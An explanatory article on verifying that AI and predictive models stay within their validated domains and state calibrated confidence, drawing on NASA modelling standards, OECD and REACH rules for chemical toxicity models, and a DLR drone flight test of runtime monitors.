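# Independent verification that AI systems stay within their validated domain and limit their confidence

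## Validated domains, confidence and independent checks

Independent verification of an AI system means that someone other than the developer checks the developer's claims about it. Two claims matter a great deal once the system is in use. The first is that it stays within the conditions under which tests have shown it to work, or that an alarm goes off when it leaves them. The second is that it expresses, and acts on, no more confidence than its results justify.

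Engineers met both problems long before machine learning. Suppose a team writes a computer model that predicts the lift on a wing. They test a wing in a wind tunnel at speeds from 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound and at angles from −4 to +8 degrees, and find that the predictions stay within 5 percent of the measured lift. Inside those ranges they can trust the model to about 5 percent. At 0.95 times the speed of sound, the model will still give a prediction with just as many decimal places, but it is extrapolating, and the team has no measurements to show whether the prediction is accurate.

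NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, calls the tested region the "domain of validation". This domain covers all the inputs for which the model's output compares well with reality. The model also runs on a wider range of inputs, and NASA lets engineers extrapolate to them. However, developers must keep a record of the domain, and anyone who uses the model outside it must attach a warning to the results that states which limit was exceeded, by how much, and how this probably affects the answer.

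The same idea applies to AI. A system's *validated domain* is the set of inputs and conditions for which there is test evidence that it performs as claimed. A single successful test provides only what NASA (2026), in a draft handbook to the standard, calls "point validation". To validate a region, testers have to vary the inputs and repeat the comparison at each setting. They should also set the pass mark beforehand, so that they don't change it because of disappointing results or a shrinking budget. The domain can grow later if the model makes a prediction beyond the tested range and new data confirm it.

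Even for ordinary engineering models, the edge of the validated domain is partly a matter of judgment, because tests cover separate points and someone has to decide how far from them the evidence still holds. According to *Outside the validation domain*, a guide from NAFEMS, an association of simulation engineers, there is not yet a single measure for deciding how far is too far.

### Drawing the boundary for an AI system

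The wing model has two inputs, so its validated domain can be drawn as a rectangle. An image classifier has thousands of inputs, one for every pixel value, and defining its domain by the range of each input is much less useful. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, which found that with data as complex as images, even ordinary test images fall outside the region that the training images span, so in that literal sense an image classifier is nearly always extrapolating.

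So developers describe the boundary in other ways, such as by listing conditions. The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the stated set of operating conditions under which a system or AI component is designed to work, such as altitude, speed, road type or weather. The term comes from automated driving, and Europe's aviation regulator has since adapted it (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*). An ODD records what the developer intends, so it can be larger than the validated domain, for example when it includes "day and night" but the system was never tested at night.

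The other way is to compare data. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it receives in use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. In their notation, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the relation between an input and its correct label, p(y|x), stays the same. The pictures are darker, but the correct label for a stop sign is unchanged. Specialists call this a covariate shift, and it can have ordinary causes, such as a blurred camera or a program that reads Fahrenheit as Celsius. In a semantic shift, the content is new, such as a kind of object that was not in the training data. An *out-of-distribution input* is an input drawn from a different distribution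 than the training data.

These boundaries do not coincide. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may never have learned the European sign if only a handful of training pictures show it.

A *runtime monitor* is a separate component that checks a system's inputs, outputs or conditions while it operates. Here, it is used to identify the *operating regime*, which is whether the system is currently inside its validated domain, near the boundary, or outside it. Performance rarely drops all at once. Guérin and colleagues took a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and increased the brightness of its test pictures. Its accuracy was 93.7 percent on the original pictures, 80.4 percent at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2 percent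 at 3, and 37.9 percent at 4. Where the domain ends in that series depends on how much error the user can tolerate, which is why a middle regime is useful.

### Leaving the domain and being wrong

Crossing the boundary of the validated domain is different from making an error, because a system can be right on an out-of-distribution input and wrong on an in-distribution one. The same experiment has an example of each. The network correctly recognized a cat in a picture at the highest brightness setting, far from anything in its training data, but misclassified an unaltered picture of a frog from the same collection as that data.

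A monitor that looks only for unfamiliar inputs will therefore reject the cat, which loses the user a good answer, and accept the frog, which is the worse mistake in a safety-critical system. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should score monitors on whether they catch the model's errors, whatever the input's origin. This seems right in the laboratory, where the correct answers are available. But the test set that supplies those answers was also collected under particular conditions, so a monitor that catches errors well on daytime pictures has its own validated domain. In a moving car, no one has the correct answers to compare with, but sensors can measure darkness and fog.

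How much a boundary helps depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues imagine six self-driving systems with the same average performance of 62.5 percent, which a test reporting only the average could not distinguish. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, and another's on how thick the fog is, so passengers can use either sensibly by choosing their trips. Two others fail in no simple pattern across these conditions, so knowing the road and weather does little to help passengers predict a failure.

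### Three things called confidence

The word "confidence" has three meanings in this field, and people slide between them easily.

*Model confidence* is the probability a system assigns, openly or internally, to its output being correct. A language model may write "I am 90 percent sure", and an image classifier computes a score for each class, but either number can differ greatly from how often the system is correct.

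The *confidence level of a test* is the long-run rate at which its statistical procedure gives a bound that holds. It does not describe anything inside the model. Suppose testers run a system on 299 independently chosen cases and see no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 percent or more, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 percent, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. The testers can therefore put the failure rate below 1 percent at a confidence level of 95 percent. This bound covers only the conditions from which they drew their cases.

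The third meaning is an auditor's degree of assurance, or how strongly the auditor believes a claim after weighing all the evidence. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes assurance as the process of justifying a claim so that it is rational to believe it. Test results are part of that justification, but they are not enough for the most dangerous systems. Critical computer-controlled systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. By the arithmetic above, testers would need about three billion runs without a failure to show that at the 95 percent level. Auditors therefore also ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions.

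For conventional software, that argument rests on a thorough understanding of how the software works internally. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is currently infeasible for machine learning, and would rather guard the AI with simpler components. But they acknowledge that a guard probably needs machine learning itself if it has to see other cars on the road.

All three meanings can appear in one sentence: an auditor may have high assurance that a test has shown, at a 95 percent confidence level, that a system is right at least 90 percent of the time when it states 90 percent confidence.

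### Calibration, and the price of caution

*Calibration* is agreement between a model's confidence and the observed share of correct outputs. (NASA's modelers use the word differently, to mean tuning a model's parameters.) Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, each with 90 percent confidence. If it is well calibrated, about 900 will be right. If a checker finds that only 720 are right, the system is overconfident by 18 percentage points, and a user who believed the stated figure got 280 wrong answers instead of the expected 100. With this many answers, chance would usually move the result by no more than about 3 points, too little to explain the gap.

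Suppose the checker then sorts the same answers by operating regime. Of 500 answers inside the validated domain, 460 were right, or 92 percent. Near the boundary, 140 of 200 were right, or 70 percent, and outside the domain, 120 of 300, or 40 percent. The stated 90 percent was about right for the half of the answers inside the domain, but it was 20 points too high near the boundary and 50 points too high outside it.

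The easiest remedy is to lower the stated confidence. If the system attaches 72 percent confidence to every answer, its average calibration is perfect, but the user still gets 280 wrong answers in 1,000. That calibration also depends on the mix of cases. If the mix shifts so that 600 in 1,000 come from outside the domain, 300 from inside and 100 from near the boundary, accuracy drops to about 59 percent while the stated confidence stays at 72. Assigning 92 percent confidence inside the domain, 70 percent near the boundary and 40 percent outside would be much better, but this works only if a monitor can tell which group a case belongs to.

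A second remedy is to keep quiet. *Abstention* is a system's refusal to give an output, or its handing of the case to a person or a fallback. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the system gives an output instead of abstaining. In the example, with a monitor that identifies the regimes perfectly, the trade looks like this:

| Cases the system answers | Coverage | Right answers | Wrong answers | Error rate |
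|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 720 | 280 | 28% |
| Inside the domain and near the boundary | 70% | 600 | 100 | 14% |
| Inside the domain only | 50% | 460 | 40 | 8% |

Going from the top row to the bottom one avoids 240 wrong answers and gives up 260 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Outside the domain, where 180 of 300 answers are wrong, abstaining is better once a wrong answer does more than two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. Near the boundary, a wrong answer has to do more than 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. These benefits depend on the monitor's accuracy. A monitor that rejected 300 cases at random would discard about 216 right answers and leave the error rate at 28 percent. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that a safety rule for when a car should refuse a trip is only as good as the risk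 estimate it uses.

The third remedy is to hand the case over to a person or a simpler backup system. This reduces the system's own coverage as much as refusing does, but the user may still get an answer. If specialists take the 300 cases outside the domain and get 270 of them right, the total number of right answers rises from 720 to 870. However, this takes up the specialists' time, and the handover itself can go wrong. Zhou and colleagues warn that relying on a human driver to take over in difficult conditions can make matters worse if the driver cannot tell early enough that such conditions are coming.

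### Who checks, and what they can check

The developer has the best access to the training data, the model and the failed experiments, but also the most to lose from a bad result. Developers can reduce this conflict of interest internally. Hodge and colleagues describe a process in which the model's builders see only the training data and independent testers verify the model before deployment, though those testers may still work for the same company.

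The customer may know things the developer doesn't, such as which cameras a hospital owns or what the weather is like on a given route. NASA splits the work along these lines, with the development team assessing what a model can do and prospective users then comparing their proposed use with the permitted ones. However, a customer usually sees little of how the system works internally and may already have paid for it.

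*Third-party verification* is a check of a claim by a body independent of both the system's developer and its user. Independence removes the most obvious reasons to bias the result, but it does not guarantee access. A third party that sees only what the developer chooses to show it is mostly checking the developer's documentation.

Any of these checkers needs a claim specific enough for a test to show it is false. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), sets out three questions: what exactly does the developer claim, what was tested, and do the two match? A verifier could test four claims about domain and confidence.

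1. The developer has stated the boundary, and test evidence covers what lies inside it. A verifier can set the stated domain beside the test records and look for conditions that appear in one and are missing from the other, such as a promise of night operation with only daytime tests.
2. The monitor detects crossings. This takes a running system. The verifier feeds it inputs from inside, near and outside the domain, and counts both the crossings it misses and its false alarms.
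3. The response works. A monitor can flag fog perfectly while the car drives on at full speed. The verifier has to trigger the alarm and see whether the system really does lower its stated confidence, abstain or hand over, and whether it does so in time.
4. Stated confidence matches results. The verifier compares the two separately for each regime, since a good average can hide an accuracy of 40 percent outside the domain. That comparison requires the correct answers, and once a system is in use they may arrive months late or never.

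## Chemical toxicity models that must state where they apply

In toxicology, a laboratory test can usually give the correct answer. But tests cost money and often kill animals, and the main reason to use a model is to avoid running them. So chemical regulators have had to work out when they can accept a model's prediction without a test result to compare it with.

Toxicologists call these models quantitative structure–activity relationships, or QSARs. A QSAR predicts a property of a chemical, such as the concentration that kills fish, from its molecular structure, on the premise that chemicals with similar structures behave similarly. The developer starts with a training set of chemicals that laboratories have tested and describes each one by one or more numbers, called *descriptors*, such as its molecular weight. The developer then fits a formula that links the descriptors to the test results.

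The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives a simple example in its *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship [(Q)SAR] Models* (2007). Suppose a toxicologist knows the narcotic effects of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, which follow a straight line when plotted against molecular weight. Pentanol belongs to the same family and its weight is between those of butanol and hexanol, so the line should predict its effect well. Methanol is lighter than all five and octanol is heavier. The line can be extended to them, but they are outside the model's *applicability domain*, the chemists' name for a validated domain.

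### How the domain became a requirement

In the early 2000s, countries differed widely in how they used QSARs, and so did agencies within the same country. Two industry associations held a workshop in Setúbal, Portugal, in March 2002, which proposed a first set of principles for judging the models. An OECD expert group tried these out in eleven case studies and revised them, and the OECD adopted the result in November 2004. Under its five principles, a QSAR meant for regulatory use should come with:

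1. a defined endpoint, meaning the exact property that the model predicts;
2. an unambiguous algorithm, so that other people can see how the model reached its answer;
3. a defined domain of applicability;
4. appropriate measures of how well the model fits its training data, how robust it is, and how well it predicts new chemicals;
5. an explanation of the mechanism, if possible.

The OECD defines the domain as the range of structures and responses in which the model predicts "with a given reliability", so one model can have several domains, depending on the reliability required. A developer who demands less reliability can cover more chemicals, which is the same trade between coverage and error that a system makes when it abstains. The third and fourth principles are also linked, because developers measure accuracy inside the domain they have drawn and can usually improve the score by drawing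 it more narrowly.

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, turned the domain into a legal condition when it came into force in 2007. Its Article 13, *General requirements for generation of information on intrinsic properties of substances*, requires companies to find out about human toxicity without tests on vertebrate animals whenever possible. Annex XI, in the 2020 text of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, then sets four conditions for using a QSAR result instead of a test:

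- the model's scientific validity has been established;
- the substance falls within the model's applicability domain;
- the result is adequate for classifying and labelling the substance, for assessing its risk, or for both;
- the company provides adequate and reliable documentation.

Under REACH, a prediction that meets these conditions can count as evidence that a hazard is present or absent. The EU's law on biocides is stricter. According to guidance from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), a QSAR may be used under that law to show that a substance has a dangerous property, but not that it lacks one.

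### Ways to draw the boundary

The simplest way to define the model's domain is to take the lowest and highest value of each descriptor in the training set. This works for the alcohols, but with two or more descriptors the ranges can include large regions with no training data. If the training set contains only small molecules that dissolve poorly in fat and large ones that dissolve well in it, a small molecule that dissolves well in fat passes both range checks, though the developer has no data on anything like it.

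Another way is to measure how close a new chemical is to its nearest neighbors in the training set. Chemists often use the Tanimoto coefficient, which is the number of structural fragments that two molecules share, divided by the number that occur in either. If one molecule has 10 fragments, the other has 12, and they share 8, the coefficient is 8/14, or 0.57. The coefficient depends on which list of fragments the chemist uses, so the same two molecules may have quite a different coefficient under another list.

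Fragments alone can also define a model's domain. Some programs split the new molecule into fragments and issue a warning if any of them is missing from the training set. This matters most when a model checks for fragments that signal toxicity. If it finds none, the chemical may be harmless, or it may contain a dangerous fragment that no training chemical had.

For a model that fits a straight line, statisticians have a more exact measure, called *leverage*. With one descriptor, the leverage of a chemical is

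h = 1/n + (x − mean)² / S

where n is the number of training chemicals, x is the new chemical's descriptor value, and S is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean in the training set. If the true relation is a straight line, h is proportional to the variance of the fitted line at x, so it shows how much the prediction there would move about if the developer repeated the work with fresh test results. The average leverage in the training set always equals the number of fitted parameters divided by n. The usual warning value is three times that average.

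Suppose 20 training chemicals have a mean descriptor value of 3, and S, the sum of squared deviations from that mean, is 40. A chemical with x = 4 has a leverage of 1/20 + 1/40 = 0.075, and one with x = 7 has a leverage of 1/20 + 16/40 = 0.45. A straight line has two parameters, its slope and its intercept, so the warning value is 3 × 2/20 = 0.30. This puts the domain's upper boundary at about x = 6.2, so the first chemical is inside the domain and the second is outside. The standard error of the line is almost two and a half times as large at x = 7 as at x = 4.

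The OECD's guidance applies this to a real model that predicts how toxic certain chemicals are to the fathead minnow, a fish, from how readily they dissolve in fat. With 86 training chemicals, the warning value is about 0.07. Six of those chemicals exceed it, as do two of the eight new chemicals the developers used to test the model.

Developers of machine-learned models still use leverage, in a version that handles many descriptors. *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* (2026), for example, uses it with a model that predicts whether chemicals interfere with a protein that carries thyroid hormone in the blood. In a nonlinear model, leverage still measures how unusual a chemical's descriptors are, but it no longer gives the variance of the prediction.

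None of these methods can detect a change in how a chemical does its damage. The toxicity of one family of aldehydes rises predictably with how well they dissolve in fat, but acrolein, the smallest member, is considerably more toxic than that relation predicts. Predictions for other chemicals are wrong because the toxicologist enters the structure of the original chemical, but the harm comes from a substance the body converts it into. The OECD considers such cases the hardest to spot in advance. Toxicologists who know the mechanism can exclude some of them by hand.

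### Are predictions better inside the domain?

Three studies from 2026 compared accuracy inside and outside the model's domain. None predicts toxicity, but they define the domain in similar ways. *ERβ-Score* predicts which compounds bind to a type of estrogen receptor, and its domain depends on similarity to the five nearest training compounds. *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* uses leverage and a limit on the size of the error. *Odor-Sight* predicts whether a compound is an odorant, and its developers judged how unfamiliar each compound was from the internal layers of their neural network.

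| Property predicted | Compounds inside | Compounds outside | Result inside | Result outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding to an estrogen receptor | 316 | 23 | 0.87 (ranking score) | 0.41 (ranking score) |
| Passage from blood to brain | 199 | 13 | 0.435 log units (typical error) | 0.960 log units (typical error) |
| Odor | 380 | 40 | 9.2% wrong | 15.0% wrong |

The ranking score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder, so a score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. For the estrogen receptor, the model ranked compounds well inside the domain but was useless outside it. The developers also made the test hard by using test compounds whose molecular skeletons differed from those of the training compounds.

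The blood–brain result is partly circular, although it looks just as clear, with errors of 0.435 log units (about 2.7 times) inside the domain and 0.960 (about 9 times) outside. Nine of the 13 outside compounds had high leverage, but the other four counted as outside only because the model's errors on them were more than three standard deviations. If that standard deviation was close to the model's overall error on the test compounds, moving these four back inside would change the errors to at least 0.48 inside and at most 0.63 outside, leaving a much smaller gap. A user can't apply the error limit to a new compound anyway, because the error is unknown until someone runs the test.

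For odor, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the true error rate outside the domain were 9.2 percent, the same as inside, six or more mistakes in 40 compounds would still occur about one time in six. Of the model's 41 mistakes, 35 were inside the domain, because most of the compounds were there. So a domain check may warn of poor predictions and still miss most of the wrong ones, as with the misclassified frog in the experiment by Guérin and colleagues.

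An earlier study, *Developing predictive models for µ opioid receptor binding* (2025), suggests that the pattern does not depend on one algorithm. The researchers built five kinds of machine-learned model and a sixth that combined them, and all six were more accurate overall inside the domain than outside. I expect the advantage to be real in general, but its size varies a lot, and often too few chemicals fall outside the domain to measure it well.

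Two methods can also disagree about the same compound. The cancer drug imatinib is unlike anything in *Odor-Sight*'s training set when compared by fragments, but it falls inside the domain because the surroundings of its individual atoms are familiar. The choice of network layer also matters. The unfamiliarity score ranked a wrong prediction above a right one 74 percent of the time at one intermediate layer, but 51 percent of the time, or about chance, at the final layer. In the blood–brain study, using leverage alone would have placed the four compounds with very large errors inside the domain.

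Cutoffs vary as well. *ERβ-Score* sets its cutoff at a similarity of 0.24, the level that 95 percent of its training compounds exceed. *MERS-Mpro Predictor* (2026), which looks for drugs against a coronavirus, uses 0.17. Each cutoff places about 93 percent of the test compounds inside the model's domain. Neither cutoff corresponds to a particular error rate, so someone still has to measure each model's accuracy on both sides of its cutoff.

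Some developers use the word "domain" differently, to mean a limit on model confidence. In *Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition* (2025), a compound is "out-of-domain" if the model gives it a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, so a very strange molecule with a probability of 0.95 would count as inside the domain. Other developers state no domain. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* (2025), which covers models of thyroid disruption, found no explicit domain for 32 of the models, or about 37 percent.

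### Separate checks for the model and the prediction

Because even a valid model can give a bad prediction, the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) has one checklist for the model and another for each prediction. The model checklist has ten items, arranged under the five principles of 2004. An assessor checks, for example, whether information from the test chemicals leaked into the training, which would make the model seem more accurate than it is. Assessors can reuse the completed model checklist when another company uses the same model for the same purpose.

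The prediction checklist has fourteen items under four new principles: the input is correct, the substance is within the domain, the prediction is reliable, and the outcome fits the regulatory purpose. The OECD distinguishes three situations for the domain, much like the operating regimes of an AI system. If the substance is clearly inside, the assessor moves on. If it is clearly outside, the assessor should normally drop the prediction unless there is a good reason to keep it, such as testing being technically impossible. If the substance is near the boundary or its position is unclear, the decision depends on the reliability items.

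The most informative of these is often how well the model predicts similar chemicals, especially ones that were not in its training set. Good results there can make a prediction acceptable for a substance that is formally outside the domain. *CAESAR models for developmental toxicity* (2010) describes a tool that helps users check this by displaying the six most similar compounds, with the measured and predicted toxicity of each.

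The assessor grades the uncertainty of each item as low, medium or high. Any item the company has not fulfilled or documented gets a high grade by default, and a high grade on an important item usually makes the whole prediction highly uncertain. The OECD generally treats low and medium as acceptable. These grades limit how much people can rely on a prediction, but they have no stated error rate, so nobody can test their calibration as they could test a claim of 90 percent confidence.

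How much uncertainty is tolerable also depends on the decision. Suppose the rules treat substances differently above and below a water solubility of 0.10 milligrams per liter. A highly uncertain prediction of 0.09 doesn't establish which side of the threshold the substance is on, even if the substance is well inside the model's domain.

Companies often combine several predictions, and agreement between models is stronger evidence when the models use different training data or methods. The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2024) adds a standard form for reporting such combined results, which the first edition lacked.

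### What the agencies check and what they find

The company that registers a chemical chooses the model, runs it and documents the result. ECHA can then check the registration. ECHA's Board of Appeal has consistently held that companies are responsible for complying with REACH and that the agency must verify that they do. The agency's staff fill in the OECD checklists themselves, according to ECHA's *OECD QSAR Assessment Framework in REACH dossier evaluation*, which answers questions from a March 2024 webinar.

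Regulators and developers have failed for years to agree on how best to define a model's domain, so ECHA uses the developer's definition and then examines the prediction's reliability separately. It can accept a prediction for a substance slightly outside the range of one descriptor if the model predicts very similar chemicals well and nothing else is wrong. It pays little attention to similarity scores and has its experts judge whether the chemicals offered for comparison make sense for the property in question.

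According to the answers, ECHA usually rejects predictions from the Danish QSAR Database because the database reports whether a substance is in the domain but not why, so the agency can't check the result. It does not accept the absence of warning fragments alone as proof that a substance is harmless. When a model has no proper documentation, ECHA advises companies to use a different one. It has also declined to publish a list of approved models, partly because companies had assumed that all predictions from an accepted model would be valid.

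ECHA says it has no legal basis for rejecting a prediction solely because the model performs poorly, but that in practice predictions from poor models often have other faults it can cite.

The consultancy CIRS, in *ECHA releases sixth REACH report on animal testing alternatives*, reports that QSARs made up only 2.7 percent of what companies submitted for registrations between 2008 and July 2025, compared with 24.4 percent for read-across, in which a company uses the test results of a similar chemical. CIRS also reports that companies' justifications for avoiding tests, particularly by read-across, often fall short of the legal requirements. *Toward Good Read-Across Practice (GRAP) Guidance* counted the reasons ECHA gave for rejecting read-across in decisions published by July 2015. The most common were that the agency could not tell exactly what the substance was (48 cases) and that supporting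 evidence was lacking (43 cases). An unclear identity would also make a QSAR prediction unusable, since the toxicologist has to enter the right structure.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which runs a separate version of REACH, found similar faults more recently. Its *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* reports that some companies used a QSAR to estimate vapor pressure without attaching the documents that show whether the substance is in the model's domain. HSE completed 13 checks that year, and six led to requests for more data. Since 2021 it has checked 51 of the 116 registrations for new substances, or 44 percent, so most companies' claims about the domain have not yet had an outside check.

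ECHA applies the same test to machine-learned models as to older ones, and by March 2024 it had accepted some of their predictions. It wants to know where the training data came from, see how the model performs on similar chemicals, and reproduce the prediction by running the tool itself. Because it can rerun the tool, it can accept some models whose algorithm is secret or too complex to explain. The requirement for reproducible predictions also rules out asking ChatGPT whether a substance is toxic, since the agency notes that the chatbot may give a completely different answer the next day.

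## A flight test of an aircraft monitor that checks operating conditions

An aircraft can leave its AI model's validated domain in seconds, so a runtime monitor has to check for this in flight. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested such a monitor on a drone that looks for people on a landing site. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and the flights.

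The drone stood in for an air taxi. As it approaches a landing pad, a camera on its underside takes pictures, and a neural network draws a box around each person it detects. If anyone is on the pad, the aircraft must abort the landing and, for example, fly to another pad. The team trained the network on a public collection of aerial pictures made for search and rescue and on pictures from their own earlier flights.

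### Two sets of limits

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the conditions in which the whole aircraft may operate, called the operational domain, from the ODD of the AI component inside it. In the DLR test, the component's limits were much tighter:

| Condition | Whole aircraft | Person detector (ODD) |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
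| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Place | Cochstedt airfield | Four partly overlapping zones on the airfield |

The aircraft was also restricted to daylight and good weather. The detector's altitude is limited because a person takes up fewer pixels from higher up. Speed is limited because it blurs the picture, and camera tilt is limited because it changes which parts of a person are visible. The zones are geofences, boundaries set by map coordinates, which keep the background to plain airfield instead of trees, streets and cars.

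The exact numbers came from the available training data and from engineering judgment. The team chose 10 m/s because they regularly fly their drones at up to that speed and the first pictures looked clear. Ten degrees was their first estimate of how far the drone would tilt as it sped up and slowed down. They report no experiment to find the speed or angle at which the detector starts to fail.

### What the two monitors measure

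The first monitor reads the flight instruments and compares altitude, speed, camera angle and position with the limits. Satellite navigation doesn't give the height above the ground, so the software subtracts the mapped height of the terrain, and errors in the map carry over to the monitor. For the geofences, the monitor reports three states (inside, close to crossing and outside), which correspond to the three operating regimes.

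The second monitor examines the picture itself. It calculates four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- *Brightness* is the average gray value of the pixels. A very low value suggests underexposure and a very high one overexposure.
- *Saturation* is the average strength of the colors, which haze reduces.
- *Entropy* measures how evenly the pixels are spread over the 256 possible shades of gray, and the team uses it as a stand-in for contrast. The formula is H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), where p(i) is the share of pixels with shade i. The software divides H by its maximum of 8, so a picture in a single shade scores 0.
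- *Edges* is the share of pixels at which a filter finds an abrupt change in brightness.

The monitor can reject a picture if one of these numbers is beyond a fixed limit or is rare in the training pictures. But like the range checks in toxicology, this can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. To deal with combinations, the team uses the *Mahalanobis distance*:

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

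Here x is the list of the picture's measurements, μ is the list of their averages in the training pictures, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which gives how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. With a single measurement, D is the number of standard deviations between that measurement and its average.

Suppose the monitor uses only brightness and entropy, which have a correlation of 0.8 in the training pictures. A new picture is one standard deviation above average in both. Its squared distance is (1 − 1.6 + 1)/0.36, or 1.11, so D is about 1.05. Another picture is one standard deviation above average in brightness and one below in entropy. Its squared distance is (1 + 1.6 + 1)/0.36, or 10, so D is about 3.16. Neither of its measurements is unusual by itself, but bright pictures in the training set rarely have low entropy. If the measurements follow a bell curve,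 99 percent of training pictures have a D below 3.03, so a cutoff there would accept the first picture and reject the second.

The leverage h that chemists use is a rescaled version of the same distance D. For a linear model with n training chemicals, h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1).

Torens and colleagues set the cutoff where there are too few training pictures to justify trusting the network. A tighter cutoff should improve accuracy but reduce coverage. Their article doesn't give the cutoff's value and refers readers to a master's thesis for details of this monitor. An outside checker would need the value because it determines which pictures count as familiar.

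A safety switch combines the results and marks a detection as trustworthy only if the flight conditions are inside the ODD and the picture is close enough to the training data. In the test, the result appeared on a video feed for an operator on the ground, and the autopilot didn't use it. In the intended design, a warning light comes on when the software rejects a picture, and a counter shows how many it has rejected in the last 30 seconds. The pilot can still see every picture and decides whether to abort.

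### Twelve flights

The team flew the drone along the same route twelve times in the first week of October 2022, with mannequins on the ground instead of people. Six flights kept to the ODD's limits on altitude, speed and camera angle, although the team cut one short after two minutes because of a power problem. On the other six, the team deliberately broke at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 meters or tilting the camera 45 degrees.

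The camera recorded 6,993 pictures. The team picked 587 at random and marked the 684 people in them by hand. They counted a detection as correct if the overlap between the network's box and the hand-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. *Precision* is the share of the network's detections that were correct, and *recall* is the share of the marked people that the network found.

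| Pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All 587 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Across all the pictures, the network missed about 335 of the 684 people and drew about 120 boxes that matched no one. Both kinds of error became much rarer when the team excluded pictures taken outside the ODD.

For the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. The drone flew at 40 meters and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so checking only those conditions would have found nothing wrong. Brightness, saturation and entropy also looked about the same as on the normal flights. Only the edge measure revealed the blur. Its highest value with the tape was 0.01, and its lowest value in the comparison pictures was 0.1.

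### How far the results reach

Inside the ODD, the detector still missed about 13 percent of the people. Misses are more dangerous than false alarms, because after a false alarm the aircraft can usually hover or go elsewhere, but after a miss it may land on someone. Torens and colleagues point out that the network can process up to 15 pictures a second, so a hovering aircraft could look at the pad many times. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person in three pictures would be about 1 in 450. They probably aren't, because someone who is hard to see against the ground in one picture will be hard to see a fraction of a second later. The test results come nowhere near the one-in-a-billion failure target for aviation's most critical functions.

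The size of the improvement also depends on the flight plan. Half the flights broke the limits on purpose, and with fewer of those, precision and recall over all pictures would have been higher to begin with. Precision and recall inside the ODD are therefore more informative than the improvement. The team doesn't report how many of the 587 pictures were inside the ODD, so readers can't calculate the coverage or judge how much of the result could be due to chance.

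The comparison shows that the limits were useful, but not how reliably the monitors detect a crossing. That would require a count of missed crossings and false alarms. The blur from three layers of tape is also a severe fault. A light smear and a sharp picture of bare concrete might both give edge values between 0.01 and 0.1.

All the evidence comes from one airfield in good daylight. The mannequins stood upright on gray base plates, whereas real people also crouch, lie down and carry umbrellas. The monitors and the detector ran on the same computer, so a single hardware fault could have disabled both. The team acknowledges that certification would require separate hardware. The team set the limits, planned the flights, labeled the pictures and calculated the scores itself. It offers the raw data on reasonable request, so another group could at least repeat the labeling.

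### What EASA asks for

EASA set out its expectations in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue dates from March 2024. Four of its objectives bear directly on the DLR system:

- *DA-03*: the applicant defines the parameters of the AI component's ODD and traces them to the aircraft's operational domain where applicable.
- *EXP-05*: the system can monitor whether its inputs are within the limits for which the component's performance is guaranteed, in both range and distribution.
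- *EXP-06*: the system can monitor whether its outputs are within specified performance limits.
- *EXP-07*: the system can monitor whether the component's outputs are within a specified level of confidence.

The team's two sets of limits address DA-03, and the two monitors address EXP-05, one for range and the other mainly for distribution. The safety switch does little for the last two objectives because it does not use the network's confidence in each box. A confidence check would also be poor at catching the worst errors, because the network draws no box around a person it misses.

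Meeting DA-03 is harder than writing a list, because the developer may leave out a parameter that matters. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses "novelty" for data that are inside the ODD as described but would be outside if the description included one more parameter. The pictures taken through the taped lens are an example, because they were inside the limits on altitude, speed and angle and became recognizable as abnormal only when the team also measured edges.

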